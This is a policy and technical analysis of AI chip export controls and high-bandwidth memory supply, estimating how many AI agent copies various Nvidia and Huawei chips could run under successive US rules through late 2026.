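When power is short, the H20 is a better choice than most old chips. With the 500-watt limit per chip used in the vendor's test, the H20 provides 8 TB/s of bandwidth per kilowatt, compared with 4.8 for the H100 and about 5.7 for the GB300. The GB300 still runs far more copies per kilowatt because its rack shares each read of the weights among many more sessions.

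### What 100,000 H20s could run

At the $11,500 per chip that IFP uses, 100,000 H20s would cost $1.15 billion. Measured by 8-bit speed, they count as 15,000 H100-equivalents. They would fill 12,500 servers, each able to hold all of Kimi K2.6's weights, so the servers would not have to exchange data during decode.

At 18 copies per server, the stockpile could run about 225,000 copies of Kimi K2.6 at 35 tokens per second. If the weights take up 590 GB, the number falls to about 190,000. Counting the stockpile as 15,000 H100-equivalents and multiplying by the number of copies each real H100 runs would give only 28,000. About seven H20s match one GB200 chip in a rack, whereas a comparison of 8-bit speeds would put the number at 17.

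Kimi K3's weights take about 1.56 TB, slightly more than the 1.54 TB of memory in two H20 servers. A group of four servers, or 32 chips, joined by an ordinary network would have 1.5 TB left for histories. That is plenty for a model with such a small cache, and the network could carry the traffic of more than 500 copies.

Memory bandwidth is again the limit. At 35 tokens per second, each pass must finish in less than 29 milliseconds. Starting the work takes about 5 milliseconds, and exchanges between servers take nearly 4 more on Erdil's figures. In the remaining 20 milliseconds, the group can read about 760 GB at 30% efficiency. That is enough for only 31 copies per group, or 97,000 in total, because even a batch this small uses over 40% of the experts, whose weights must all be read.

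This estimate assumes software as good as the software Epoch AI calibrated on, but Hopper chips do not have software that good for Kimi K3. The same method predicts that a GB300 rack runs about 13 times as many copies of K3 per unit of chip power as H200s do, while NVIDIA reports up to 80 times as many, which is about six times the prediction. If the H20 fell short of its estimate by the same factor of six, the stockpile would run only about 16,000 copies.

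| Model and set-up | Copies on 100,000 H20s |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, 4 new input tokens per output token | 225,000 |
| Kimi K2.6, 26 new input tokens per output token | 67,000 |
| Kimi K2.6, with prefill on 4,700 additional B200s | 340,000 |
| Kimi K3, with well-tuned software | 97,000 |
| Kimi K3, with the shortfall seen on H200s | 16,000 |

The B200s in the third row add about 115,000 copies when they handle prefill for the H20s, but would run only about 27,000 on their own.

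Even the estimates for Kimi K2.6 may be too high. Artificial Analysis measured 1.4 agents per H200, including agents that were waiting for tools, and the agents' histories were much shorter than 88,000 tokens. That test used a larger model and software that its engineers had not fully tuned. But running 225,000 copies would require more than two active agents on each H20, and nobody has published a test of H20s on long agent sessions.

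## What export rules measure

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, sets US rules on AI chip exports. Since 2022, BIS has restricted chip exports based on various combinations of arithmetic speed, link speed, chip area and memory bandwidth, but not memory capacity.

| Date | Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Arithmetic speed and link speed together | 4,800 (TFLOP/s × bits) and 600 GB/s |
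| October 2023 | Arithmetic speed, alone or with performance density | 4,800 alone, lower for dense chips |
| December 2024 | Bandwidth density of HBM | 2 GB/s per mm² |
| April 2025 | Memory bandwidth, link speed or their sum | Reportedly 1,400, 1,100 or 1,700 GB/s |
| January 2026 | Arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth | 21,000 and 6,500 GB/s, below which China may get licences |
| November 2026 | Arithmetic speed of chips rented to Chinese companies | 12 million in total |

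### From link speed to performance density

The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on October 2022 IFR* (2023) summarises the first rule as a limit on China's development and production of certain chips and chipmaking equipment. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both of two limits. One was 4,800 for its speed in TFLOP/s multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An A100 does 312 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, which gives 4,992. The other was a total link speed of 600 GB/s, counting both directions, which the A100 exactly meets.

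Nvidia kept the chips' arithmetic speed, cut their links to 400 GB/s and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. Slower links hinder training but hardly affect agents. An H100 server running 15 copies of Kimi K2.6 sends about 28 GB/s between its chips, and eight H800s could send 1,600 GB/s. An H800 can therefore run about as many copies as an H100.

BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the link test. The product of speed and bits became "total processing performance", or TPP, and BIS added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Density matters because a buyer could otherwise get the same total speed from a larger number of small, fast chips. The new rule covered a data-centre chip if any of these was true:

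- TPP of at least 4,800
- TPP of at least 2,400 and density of at least 1.6
- TPP of at least 1,600 and density of at least 3.2

Within about two weeks of the rule's publication, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported that Nvidia already had samples of three new chips for China. The figures in Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* show how closely Nvidia designed them to the limits:

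| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Limit it narrowly avoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.13 | Density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 |

Neither TPP nor performance density includes memory, so Nvidia could give the H20 more memory and memory bandwidth than the H100. Patel and colleagues wrote that one of the three chips was over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models.

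The Bureau of Industry and Security first limited memory in December 2024, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2025) notes that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has its own entry in the control list, 3A090.c. The limit is 2 GB/s of bandwidth per square millimetre of the memory stack or package. A stack of HBM3, the type on the H100, delivers about 800 GB/s from roughly 110 mm², or about 7 GB/s per mm². But the entry leaves out HBM already mounted beside a processor, so Nvidia could still ship H20s with 96 GB of HBM each.

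### How the H20 came to need a licence

The US government restricted the H20 through a letter to Nvidia instead of a published threshold. Nvidia told investors that on April 9, 2025 the government had begun requiring a licence for the H20 and for any chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

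According to a *Financial Times* report, Intel told its Chinese customers that a chip needed a licence if it had 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth, 1,100 GB/s of input and output, or 1,700 GB/s in total. These are the only public figures, and investingLive and TrendForce's *Intel Reportedly Faces New U.S. AI Chip Crackdown on China* both take them from that report.

These figures do not quite match Nvidia's wording. The H20's memory bandwidth is 4,000 GB/s, nearly three times the reported limit, so a chip could fall well short of "achieving" it and still need a licence. The H20 appears to stay under the input-output limit, since its links carry 900 GB/s in both directions and its connection to the server adds about 130 GB/s. But it exceeds the memory and combined limits by a wide margin, so the reported figures are consistent with its needing a licence. BIS has not published these figures. Tom's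 Hardware's *Nvidia readies cut-down HGX H20 GPU for China* reported that Nvidia was planning another version to fit them.

The government later relented, with little effect on sales. In August 2025 the administration announced that Nvidia could sell to approved buyers in return for 15% of the proceeds, but Fortune (2025) quoted Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, as saying that no regulation had codified this. According to Nvidia's annual report, sales under the H20 licences were about $60 million. At $11,500 each, that is about 5,200 chips, enough to run about 12,000 copies of Kimi K2.6.

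### The ceiling for H200-class chips

In December 2025, President Trump announced that the US would allow H200 sales to China for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on January 15. BIS had previously presumed it would deny applications to export these chips to China. It now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Chips at or above either limit still face a presumption of denial.

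The rule names two chips that qualify, and Tom's Hardware gives their specifications:

| | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 21,000 | 6,500 GB/s | None |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 GB/s | 141 GB |
| AMD MI325X | 20,800 | 6,000 GB/s | 256 GB |

Applicants have to state how much memory the chip has, but no amount disqualifies it. When running Kimi K2.6, eight MI325Xs can hold about 500 88,000-token histories, compared with 200 on eight H200s.

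Other conditions make it hard to design a chip to fit under the ceiling. The product must already have been on sale in the US when BIS published the rule, and shipments to China and Macau can be at most half of those to US customers. That would leave little or no allowance for a model made only for China, as the H20 was. A US laboratory must also test samples from each shipment, and the exporter must list remote users from China and several other countries. The change applies only to exports from the US. BIS still presumes it will deny applications to send the same chips to China from a third country.

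### The rules in December 2026

Chinese companies can still apply for H200-class chips, but Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US commerce official, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

China was also restricting purchases. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had received their first deliveries. The US allowed each company up to about 100,000 chips, but China required most of them to stay outside the mainland. A full allowance could run about 290,000 copies of Kimi K2.6 at 35 tokens per second. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), says Beijing would rather build demand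 for Chinese chips.

Nvidia then ended the sales itself. On November 17, Kress, by then acting chief executive, said the company would no longer ship licensed Hopper products to China, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). This policy could change again. Jensen Huang, who had defended selling to China, left as chief executive the week before Kress's announcement but was back by December 1, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026).

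The largest recent change, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers rented chips and took effect on November 19. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre in any country if it knows the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million TPP, summed over all the chips involved. Data centres that already provide more than this have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social networks, are exempt.

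The same rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the US are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that the government never enforced. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps a separate rule on hold until January 10, 2027. That rule would extend restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates.

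### Four chips against the thresholds

The next table compares an H20, an H200 and two hypothetical chips with the H20's arithmetic speed and area. One hypothetical chip has 512 GB of ordinary, slow memory, and the other has the SRAM and fast links of a Groq 3 LPU but no DRAM.

| | H20 | H200 | Slow-memory chip | SRAM chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 | 2,368 | 2,368 |
| Memory | 96 GB | 141 GB | 512 GB | 0.5 GB |
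| DRAM bandwidth | 4,000 GB/s | 4,800 GB/s | 1,000 GB/s | 0 |
| Links, both directions | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 400 GB/s | 2,400 GB/s |
| October 2022 limits | Passes | Needs a licence | Passes | Passes |
| October 2023 limits | Passes | Needs a licence | Passes | Passes |
| April 2025 limits, as reported | Needs a licence | Needs a licence | Passes | Needs a licence, for its links |
| January 2026 ceilings | Below both | Below both | Below both | Below both |

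The slow-memory chip passes every test, but how many agents it could run depends on their speed. A server with eight of these chips has room for about 1,160 histories of 88,000 tokens each with Kimi K2.6. At 35 tokens per second and Epoch AI's 30% bandwidth efficiency, it could run three or four copies, compared with 18 on an H20 server. At 3 tokens per second, it could run about 100, slightly more than the 87 that fit in the H20 server's memory. Three tokens per second is slow for an AI agent, but it is nearly twice the pace at which Aschenbrenner assumes a person thinks. A bandwidth limit therefore slows copies down more than it reduces the number a company can run.

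The rules' definition of bandwidth leaves out SRAM. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that "total DRAM bandwidth" means traffic between the chip and DRAM, so an LPU's 150 TB/s of SRAM bandwidth counts as zero. The hypothetical SRAM chip would pass all the tests if its maker cut the bandwidth of its links below 1,100 GB/s.

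The gap affects the copies' speed more than their number, because a thousand such chips would hold Kimi K2.6 and only three long histories. A buyer could get around this by storing the histories on H200s, much as Nvidia pairs LPUs with Rubin GPUs. Real SRAM chips may also exceed the limits on total processing performance (TPP). Cerebras' WSE-3 would pass the April 2025 tests, but its TPP of about 250,000 is far above any of the limits.

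A January 2025 BIS rule also constrains SRAM chips indirectly. It told chip factories to presume that an advanced chip needs a licence unless they can show otherwise. For chips exported in 2027, ArentFox Schiff says one way to show this is to confirm that the package has no HBM and fewer than 35 billion transistors. A standard SRAM cell uses six transistors per bit, so a package that qualifies this way can hold at most about 0.7 GB of SRAM. Even 0.5 GB takes about 24 billion transistors, leaving about 11 billion for everything else. The November 2026 rule narrows which chip designers can use this route.

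### Arguments over limits on memory

The case for limiting memory or bandwidth is that arithmetic speed greatly understates how well some chips can run agents. In 2025, the Institute for Progress (IFP) objected to pending exports of over 1.3 million H20s to Chinese companies. Measured by 8-bit speed, these chips would equal about 195,000 H100s. But together they could run around 2.9 million copies of Kimi K2.6 with long histories, as many as 1.6 million H100s could. IFP also cited the risk of diversion, saying that one buyer, Tencent, had very probably broken existing supercomputer rules by putting H20s into a facility for training a large model.

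Bandwidth is probably a better quantity to limit than capacity. Ordinary servers often have terabytes of DRAM, so a capacity limit would have to apply only to fast memory to avoid restricting much of the computer industry. Operators can also move the histories of waiting agents to SSDs, which chip thresholds don't cover. And a capacity limit would become much less effective as histories take up less memory. For example, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs about a fortieth of the cache that Kimi K2.6 does.

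A bandwidth limit can also restrict ordinary products. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card, has a bandwidth of about 1,800 GB/s, well above the limit reported in April 2025. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained in *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025) that the Diffusion Rule covered a "vast array of mainstream computing products", including consumer chips and older models already in use around the world. That rule was much broader than a bandwidth limit, but the same objection applies to any threshold that ignores how many chips a buyer wants. A limit on the total shipped to each customer would still let someone buy a few cards.

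The other cost is lost sales. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge when the H20 began to need a licence. Kessler defended the H200 policy by saying that sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, January 2026). China has refused most deliveries, which weakens that argument because permission to sell brought little trade.

Chipmakers have redesigned their products after each new threshold, which is a serious objection to choosing any single number. But redesign sacrifices performance. Nvidia gave up 85% of the H100's arithmetic speed to escape the 2023 rule, and a chip that also met the reported 2025 limits would lose nearly two thirds of the H20's bandwidth. A combined limit on memory bandwidth and link speed makes redesign harder, because a maker cannot simply trade one for the other. The January 2026 requirement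 that a chip already be on sale in the US excludes new designs altogether.

BIS could in principle set a limit on the measured number of agents per chip, which would cover memory, links and arithmetic together. But that number depends on the model and the software, and engineers have doubled or tripled the throughput of chips already on sale. An exporter could not tell whether a legal chip would exceed the limit after the next update.

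### Chips that Chinese companies rent

Limits on shipments do little if a company can rent the same chips abroad. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, and quotes an export lawyer who says the training may have taken place in foreign data centres. Smuggling is another route. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) cites SemiAnalysis' estimate that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At the power an H200 server draws per chip, that is over a million chips.

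The November 2026 rule addresses renting, but it counts chips by TPP. The H20's specifications put it outside the control-list entries that the rule covers, so a foreign data centre could apparently rent out any number of H20s. The table shows how many copies of Kimi K2.6 would fit under the threshold if BIS did count H20s, at 35 tokens per second with 88,000 tokens of history. The third column replaces the TPP threshold with a bandwidth limit of 3,640 TB/s, which allows the same number of H200s. The last column applies both limits.

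| Chip | 12 million TPP | Equivalent bandwidth limit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 11,400 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| H200 | 2,200 | 2,200 | 2,200 |
| GB200 in racks | 4,800 | 7,300 | 4,800 |
| GB300 in racks | 3,200 | 7,300 | 3,200 |

Under the TPP limit, the number of copies varies by a factor of five between chips. A bandwidth limit alone reduces this variation only somewhat, because it doesn't account for the advantage of 72-chip racks. With both limits, the factor falls to about 2.4.

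Agents can also run in small, separate groups. Twelve million TPP is about 760 H200s or four GB200 racks, which is very little for training a leading model but enough to run thousands of copies. A Chinese lab that rented four racks at each of 100 sites could run over 460,000 copies. BIS counts "linked" data centres together, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. It is unclear whether 100 groups of agents working on one research project would count as linked. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese labs may now train models at home and run them overseas.

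The rule will still be costly to foreign data centres and their suppliers. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled since BIS issued the rule, and the investment bank Jefferies forecasts that Nvidia will lose $44–62 billion in data-centre revenue next year. China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026).

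## High-bandwidth memory supply as a limit on the number of copies

Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the world's HBM. Chipmakers can finish only as many AI chips as they have memory for, so a shortage of HBM limits the number of copies even when factories could make more processors.

### How HBM is made

An HBM stack consists of 8 or more thin DRAM chips on top of one another. The maker etches vertical holes through each DRAM wafer and fills them with copper so that signals can pass between layers. It then grinds the wafer down to a few tens of micrometres, cuts it into chips and joins them with tiny solder bumps. One bad layer can spoil a stack. If each layer had a 98% chance of working, 85% of 8-layer stacks would work but only 78% of 12-layer ones.

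Next, a packaging company mounts the stacks and the processor side by side on an interposer, a sheet of silicon with thousands of fine wires. This shortens the distance data has to travel, which makes transfer faster and more energy efficient (An and Zhao, 2026, *Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era*). TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced processors, does most of this packaging under the name CoWoS.

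The processors come from production lines that also make chips for phones and PCs, so an AI company that needs more of them can outbid other customers. HBM and CoWoS packaging go almost entirely to AI chips, so getting more of either usually means waiting for new capacity.

### Packaging and memory as bottlenecks

In March 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of CoWoS packaging capacity and of HBM by value in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor production. It concluded that packaging and HBM were the main bottlenecks. The percentages are approximate because Epoch AI derived them from chip sales, which it inferred from company revenues.

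The high shares alone don't prove a shortage, since few other companies buy HBM or CoWoS. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) provides stronger evidence. All three HBM makers were effectively sold out in May, and customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines. HBM's share of an AI chip's component costs had also grown from about half in early 2024 to two thirds by the end of 2025.

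Packaging was the tighter limit until early 2025, and memory has been since. TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* cites a TrendForce projection that the shortfall in CoWoS packaging will shrink from about 20% in early 2026 to 10% by the end of the year. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027, and says processor production will become a more serious limit as AI takes a larger share of it.

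### What happens if HBM supply halves

Suppose a company expects enough HBM for 1,000 GB200 racks and gets half. It can build 500 full racks or, if it can get enough processors, all 1,000 with half the memory each. To halve the memory, it can use either shorter stacks or fewer of them. Shorter stacks hold less but can keep the same bandwidth, because the connection to the processor doesn't change. Using fewer stacks reduces both capacity and bandwidth.

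The table shows how many copies of Kimi K2.6 the racks could run at Epoch AI's measured efficiencies, with 88,000 tokens of history per copy and no speculative decoding.

| Work | Limit at full supply | Full supply | 500 full racks | 1,000 racks, half-height stacks | 1,000 racks, half as many stacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens per second, 4 new input tokens per output token | Capacity | 4.2 million | 2.1 million | 2.0 million | 2.0 million |
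| 35 tokens per second, 4 new input tokens per output token | Bandwidth | 1.16 million | 580,000 | 1.16 million | 500,000 |
| 35 tokens per second, 26 new input tokens per output token | Arithmetic | 910,000 | 460,000 | 910,000 | 500,000 |

If the company builds half as many racks, the number of copies halves regardless of which limit applies, because each missing rack also means less arithmetic and bandwidth. If it uses half-height stacks instead, it loses copies only when capacity is the limit. When arithmetic is the limit, it can also remove up to about 18% of the stacks before bandwidth becomes the limit and the number of copies starts to fall.

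Nvidia already appears to be considering this trade. Early reports gave its future Rubin Ultra chip 1 TB of memory, but Epoch AI cites recent reports that Nvidia is looking at versions with as little as 192 GB because of the shortage. With less memory per chip, the histories of waiting agents would have to move to ordinary memory or SSDs sooner, and very large models would need more chips just to hold their weights.

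### China's supply of HBM

Chinese companies stockpiled foreign HBM before the US restricted exports in December 2024. Epoch AI puts the stockpile at roughly 13 million stacks of 16 GB, enough for 1–2 million of Huawei's Ascend AI chips. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to China that December. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the stockpile and expects it to run out in 2026.

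China's main producer of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is CXMT. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT devoted 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, and will devote 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI assumes that a smaller company, XMC, makes a tenth as much. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the two companies will supply enough HBM in 2026 for about 240,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips. To get this figure, Epoch AI treats SemiAnalysis' numbers as year-end rates and allows five months from starting a wafer to finishing a chip. Without those two assumptions, the estimate would be about four times as high.

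Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, summarise the Epoch AI study that contains these estimates. The study's full forecast for Huawei's 2026 production is 1.5 million chips:

| Chip | Number | Memory | Bandwidth | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | Chinese memory, probably not HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 |
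| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 96 GB | 4 TB/s | CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 96 GB | 4 TB/s | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

The smuggling figures are the least certain. Epoch AI inferred them from unusually high revenues at two distributors and calls the result highly speculative.

Huawei says it designed the memory on both 950 chips, but it may not manufacture it. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses something close to LPDDR, the cheaper memory found in phones. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory sits too far from the processor to be HBM. Huawei also lists a 144 GB version of the 950DT with the same bandwidth. The 96 GB version probably uses shorter stacks, which are easier for CXMT to make.

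The 1.5 million chips equal about 880,000 H100s in arithmetic speed, or less than 4% of what Nvidia will produce in 2026 (6% at the top of Epoch AI's range). They equal about 1.15 million H100s in memory bandwidth, or between 5% and 6% of Nvidia's output.

### China's share of the world's AI computing power

Using customs records and Chinese production data, Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. Epoch AI usually gives such totals in H100-equivalents, as does ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, so the totals don't reflect memory.

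China's share would be higher if Epoch AI counted bandwidth. Its 10% share of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 is 2 million. The 1.46 million H20s in IFP's count contribute only about 220,000 of those 2 million, but they have as much bandwidth as 1.7 million H100s. Counting the H20s by bandwidth, and leaving other chips unchanged, raises China's share to about 16%.

Counting copies gives China a lower share, because the United States and its allies have most of the 72-chip racks. Based on the earlier estimates for Kimi K2.6 at 35 tokens per second, about 8% of the world's copies could have run in China at the end of 2025 if it had no such racks. Smuggled racks would raise that figure, and including Google's chips would lower it because they also work in large groups.

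Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that it has about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs in operation, based on its power capacity, estimated from satellite images of its cooling equipment, and on which Huawei chips were available when each building opened. These chips equal 81,000 H100s (90% range 36,000 to 141,000), about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 104,000 H100-equivalents by late December 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028, when a building with Ascend 950DTs should open.

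These figures also measure arithmetic speed. Horinger's 910Cs have as much memory as 1,000 GB200 racks and as much bandwidth as 580. If Colossus 2 were made up entirely of GB200 racks, it would have about 6,300 of them. Horinger would then have about 16% of its memory and 9% of its bandwidth, so Colossus 2 is far ahead on every measure.

### Cheaper memory

Half of Huawei's 2026 chips use no high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The 950PR is meant for prefill, which needs less bandwidth than decode, and Huawei saves its HBM for chips that do decode. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 has similar specifications, and Epoch AI thinks US labs may be using it for prefill too.

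With four new input tokens per output token, one 950PR could do the prefill for about 18 copies of Kimi K2.6, or over 13 million copies for the year's production. Huawei's HBM chips could do the decoding for at most about 5 million, so a shortage of HBM would still set the number. But if agents read 26 new tokens for each one they write, the 950PRs could serve only about 2 million copies, and Huawei would need more of them. (These estimates and the ones below assume that Huawei's software is as efficient as Nvidia's, which it probably isn't yet.)

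The 950PR is much worse at decode than the 950DT. In a group of 64, each 950PR could run about 1.5 copies at 35 tokens per second, compared with 6.6 for each 950DT. At 10 tokens per second, the 950PR could run 12 and the 950DT 28. An operator that can accept slow copies therefore loses a smaller share of its copies by using cheap memory.

### Larger groups of weaker chips

Connecting more chips reduces the HBM taken up by duplicate weights, though the total amount of HBM stays the same. On a server with eight 96 GB 950DTs, Kimi K2.6's weights fill about two thirds of the memory. In a group of 64, they fill 8%, and reading them is split across all the chips.

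| Ascend 950DTs in the group | Copies per chip at 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|
| 8 | 2.3 |
| 64 | 6.6 |
| 384 | 8.7 |
| 8,192 | At most 9.1 |

Most of the gain comes from the first 64 chips, the number Huawei puts in one rack. Huawei's planned groups of 8,192 chips would add little for a model of this size, and distant chips in them share slower links. A model with several times as many weights would benefit more.

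Large groups also use more power. Tom's Hardware reports that the 384-chip CloudMatrix draws about 559 kW, nearly four times as much as a GB200 rack. The CloudMatrix could run about 2,650 copies, or 4.7 per kilowatt, compared with about 8 per kilowatt on the GB200 rack. SemiAnalysis argues that this is a sensible tradeoff in China, where power is relatively abundant.

### Smaller caches and on-chip memory

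Models that store their context in a smaller cache, such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, need far less memory and bandwidth per copy. This benefits owners of Nvidia chips as well as owners of Huawei chips, and perhaps benefits them more. Nvidia's B300 has twice the bandwidth of Huawei's 950DT and nearly seven times its 4-bit arithmetic speed. If smaller caches make arithmetic the limit, Huawei's disadvantage per chip grows.

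Chips that keep everything in SRAM need no HBM, and China may have spare factory capacity to make them. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, will be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, while Ascend production needs at most 20,000. If 10,000 wafers a month went to wafer-sized chips with as much SRAM as Cerebras', they would provide about 5.3 PB of SRAM a year. That is less than a quarter of the HBM that Huawei gets from Chinese producers in 2026, before allowing for defects or SMIC's less advanced process. That much SRAM would suit a modest number of very fast copies.

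### Huawei chips in service

DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for V4.1-Flash. This is good evidence that Huawei's chips and software work for a real service, but V4.1-Flash needs unusually little memory to cache histories, so a model with a larger cache would be a harder test.

TechNode (2026) reported in September that DeepSeek also plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to run its models. They would equal about 81,000 H100s in arithmetic speed. In groups of 64, they could run about a million copies of Kimi K2.6 at 35 tokens per second, roughly seven times as many as 81,000 H100s in ordinary servers.

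The timing depends on how fast Huawei can produce the chips. At 96 GB per chip, DeepSeek's order would take two thirds of the HBM that Huawei is likely to get from Chinese producers in 2026, and at 144 GB, all of it. Other customers are also waiting, and Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad.

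### Whether HBM is the strongest point of control

The argument for controlling HBM is that China has enough processor capacity to make many more AI chips, but not enough memory to finish them. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output, measured by arithmetic speed, would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese producers in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

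The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, makes the stronger claim that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's output. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, under which a 26-fold increase would match Nvidia's entire 2026 output.

However, Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that Chinese chips have begun to run popular models and to train some, and suggests that AI development could come to centre on China. Chinese memory makers can still import many of the machines they need. Epoch AI lists few export restrictions on tools for thinning, cutting and bonding chips, although the US controls the tools that fill the chips' vertical holes with copper.

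How quickly the control weakens depends on the metric. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the ratio of Nvidia's future production to what Huawei could produce with Chinese HBM alone.

| Measure | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 | 11 |
| Memory bandwidth | 71 | 32 |
| Arithmetic speed | About 200 | About 100 |

In 2028, China would still be a hundred times behind in arithmetic speed but only eleven times behind in memory capacity, which matters most for slow copies with long histories. For copies running at 35 tokens per second, memory bandwidth is the better guide.

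HBM supply looks like the strongest limit on China's own chip production until about 2028. After that, Epoch AI expects the weakness of Huawei's processors to matter more, which would make controls on the machines that print advanced chips more important. In Epoch's optimistic scenario, Huawei produces the equivalent of 12–18 million H100s in 2030, at most 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

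Controls on HBM do not stop memory from arriving on finished chips. SemiAnalysis thinks a million or more restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If they were all H200s, they would carry about 140 PB of HBM, six times what Chinese producers will supply to Huawei in 2026. Legal sales could have a similar effect. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, describes the US as still undecided about whether to bargain with China over chip controls or enforce them strictly.
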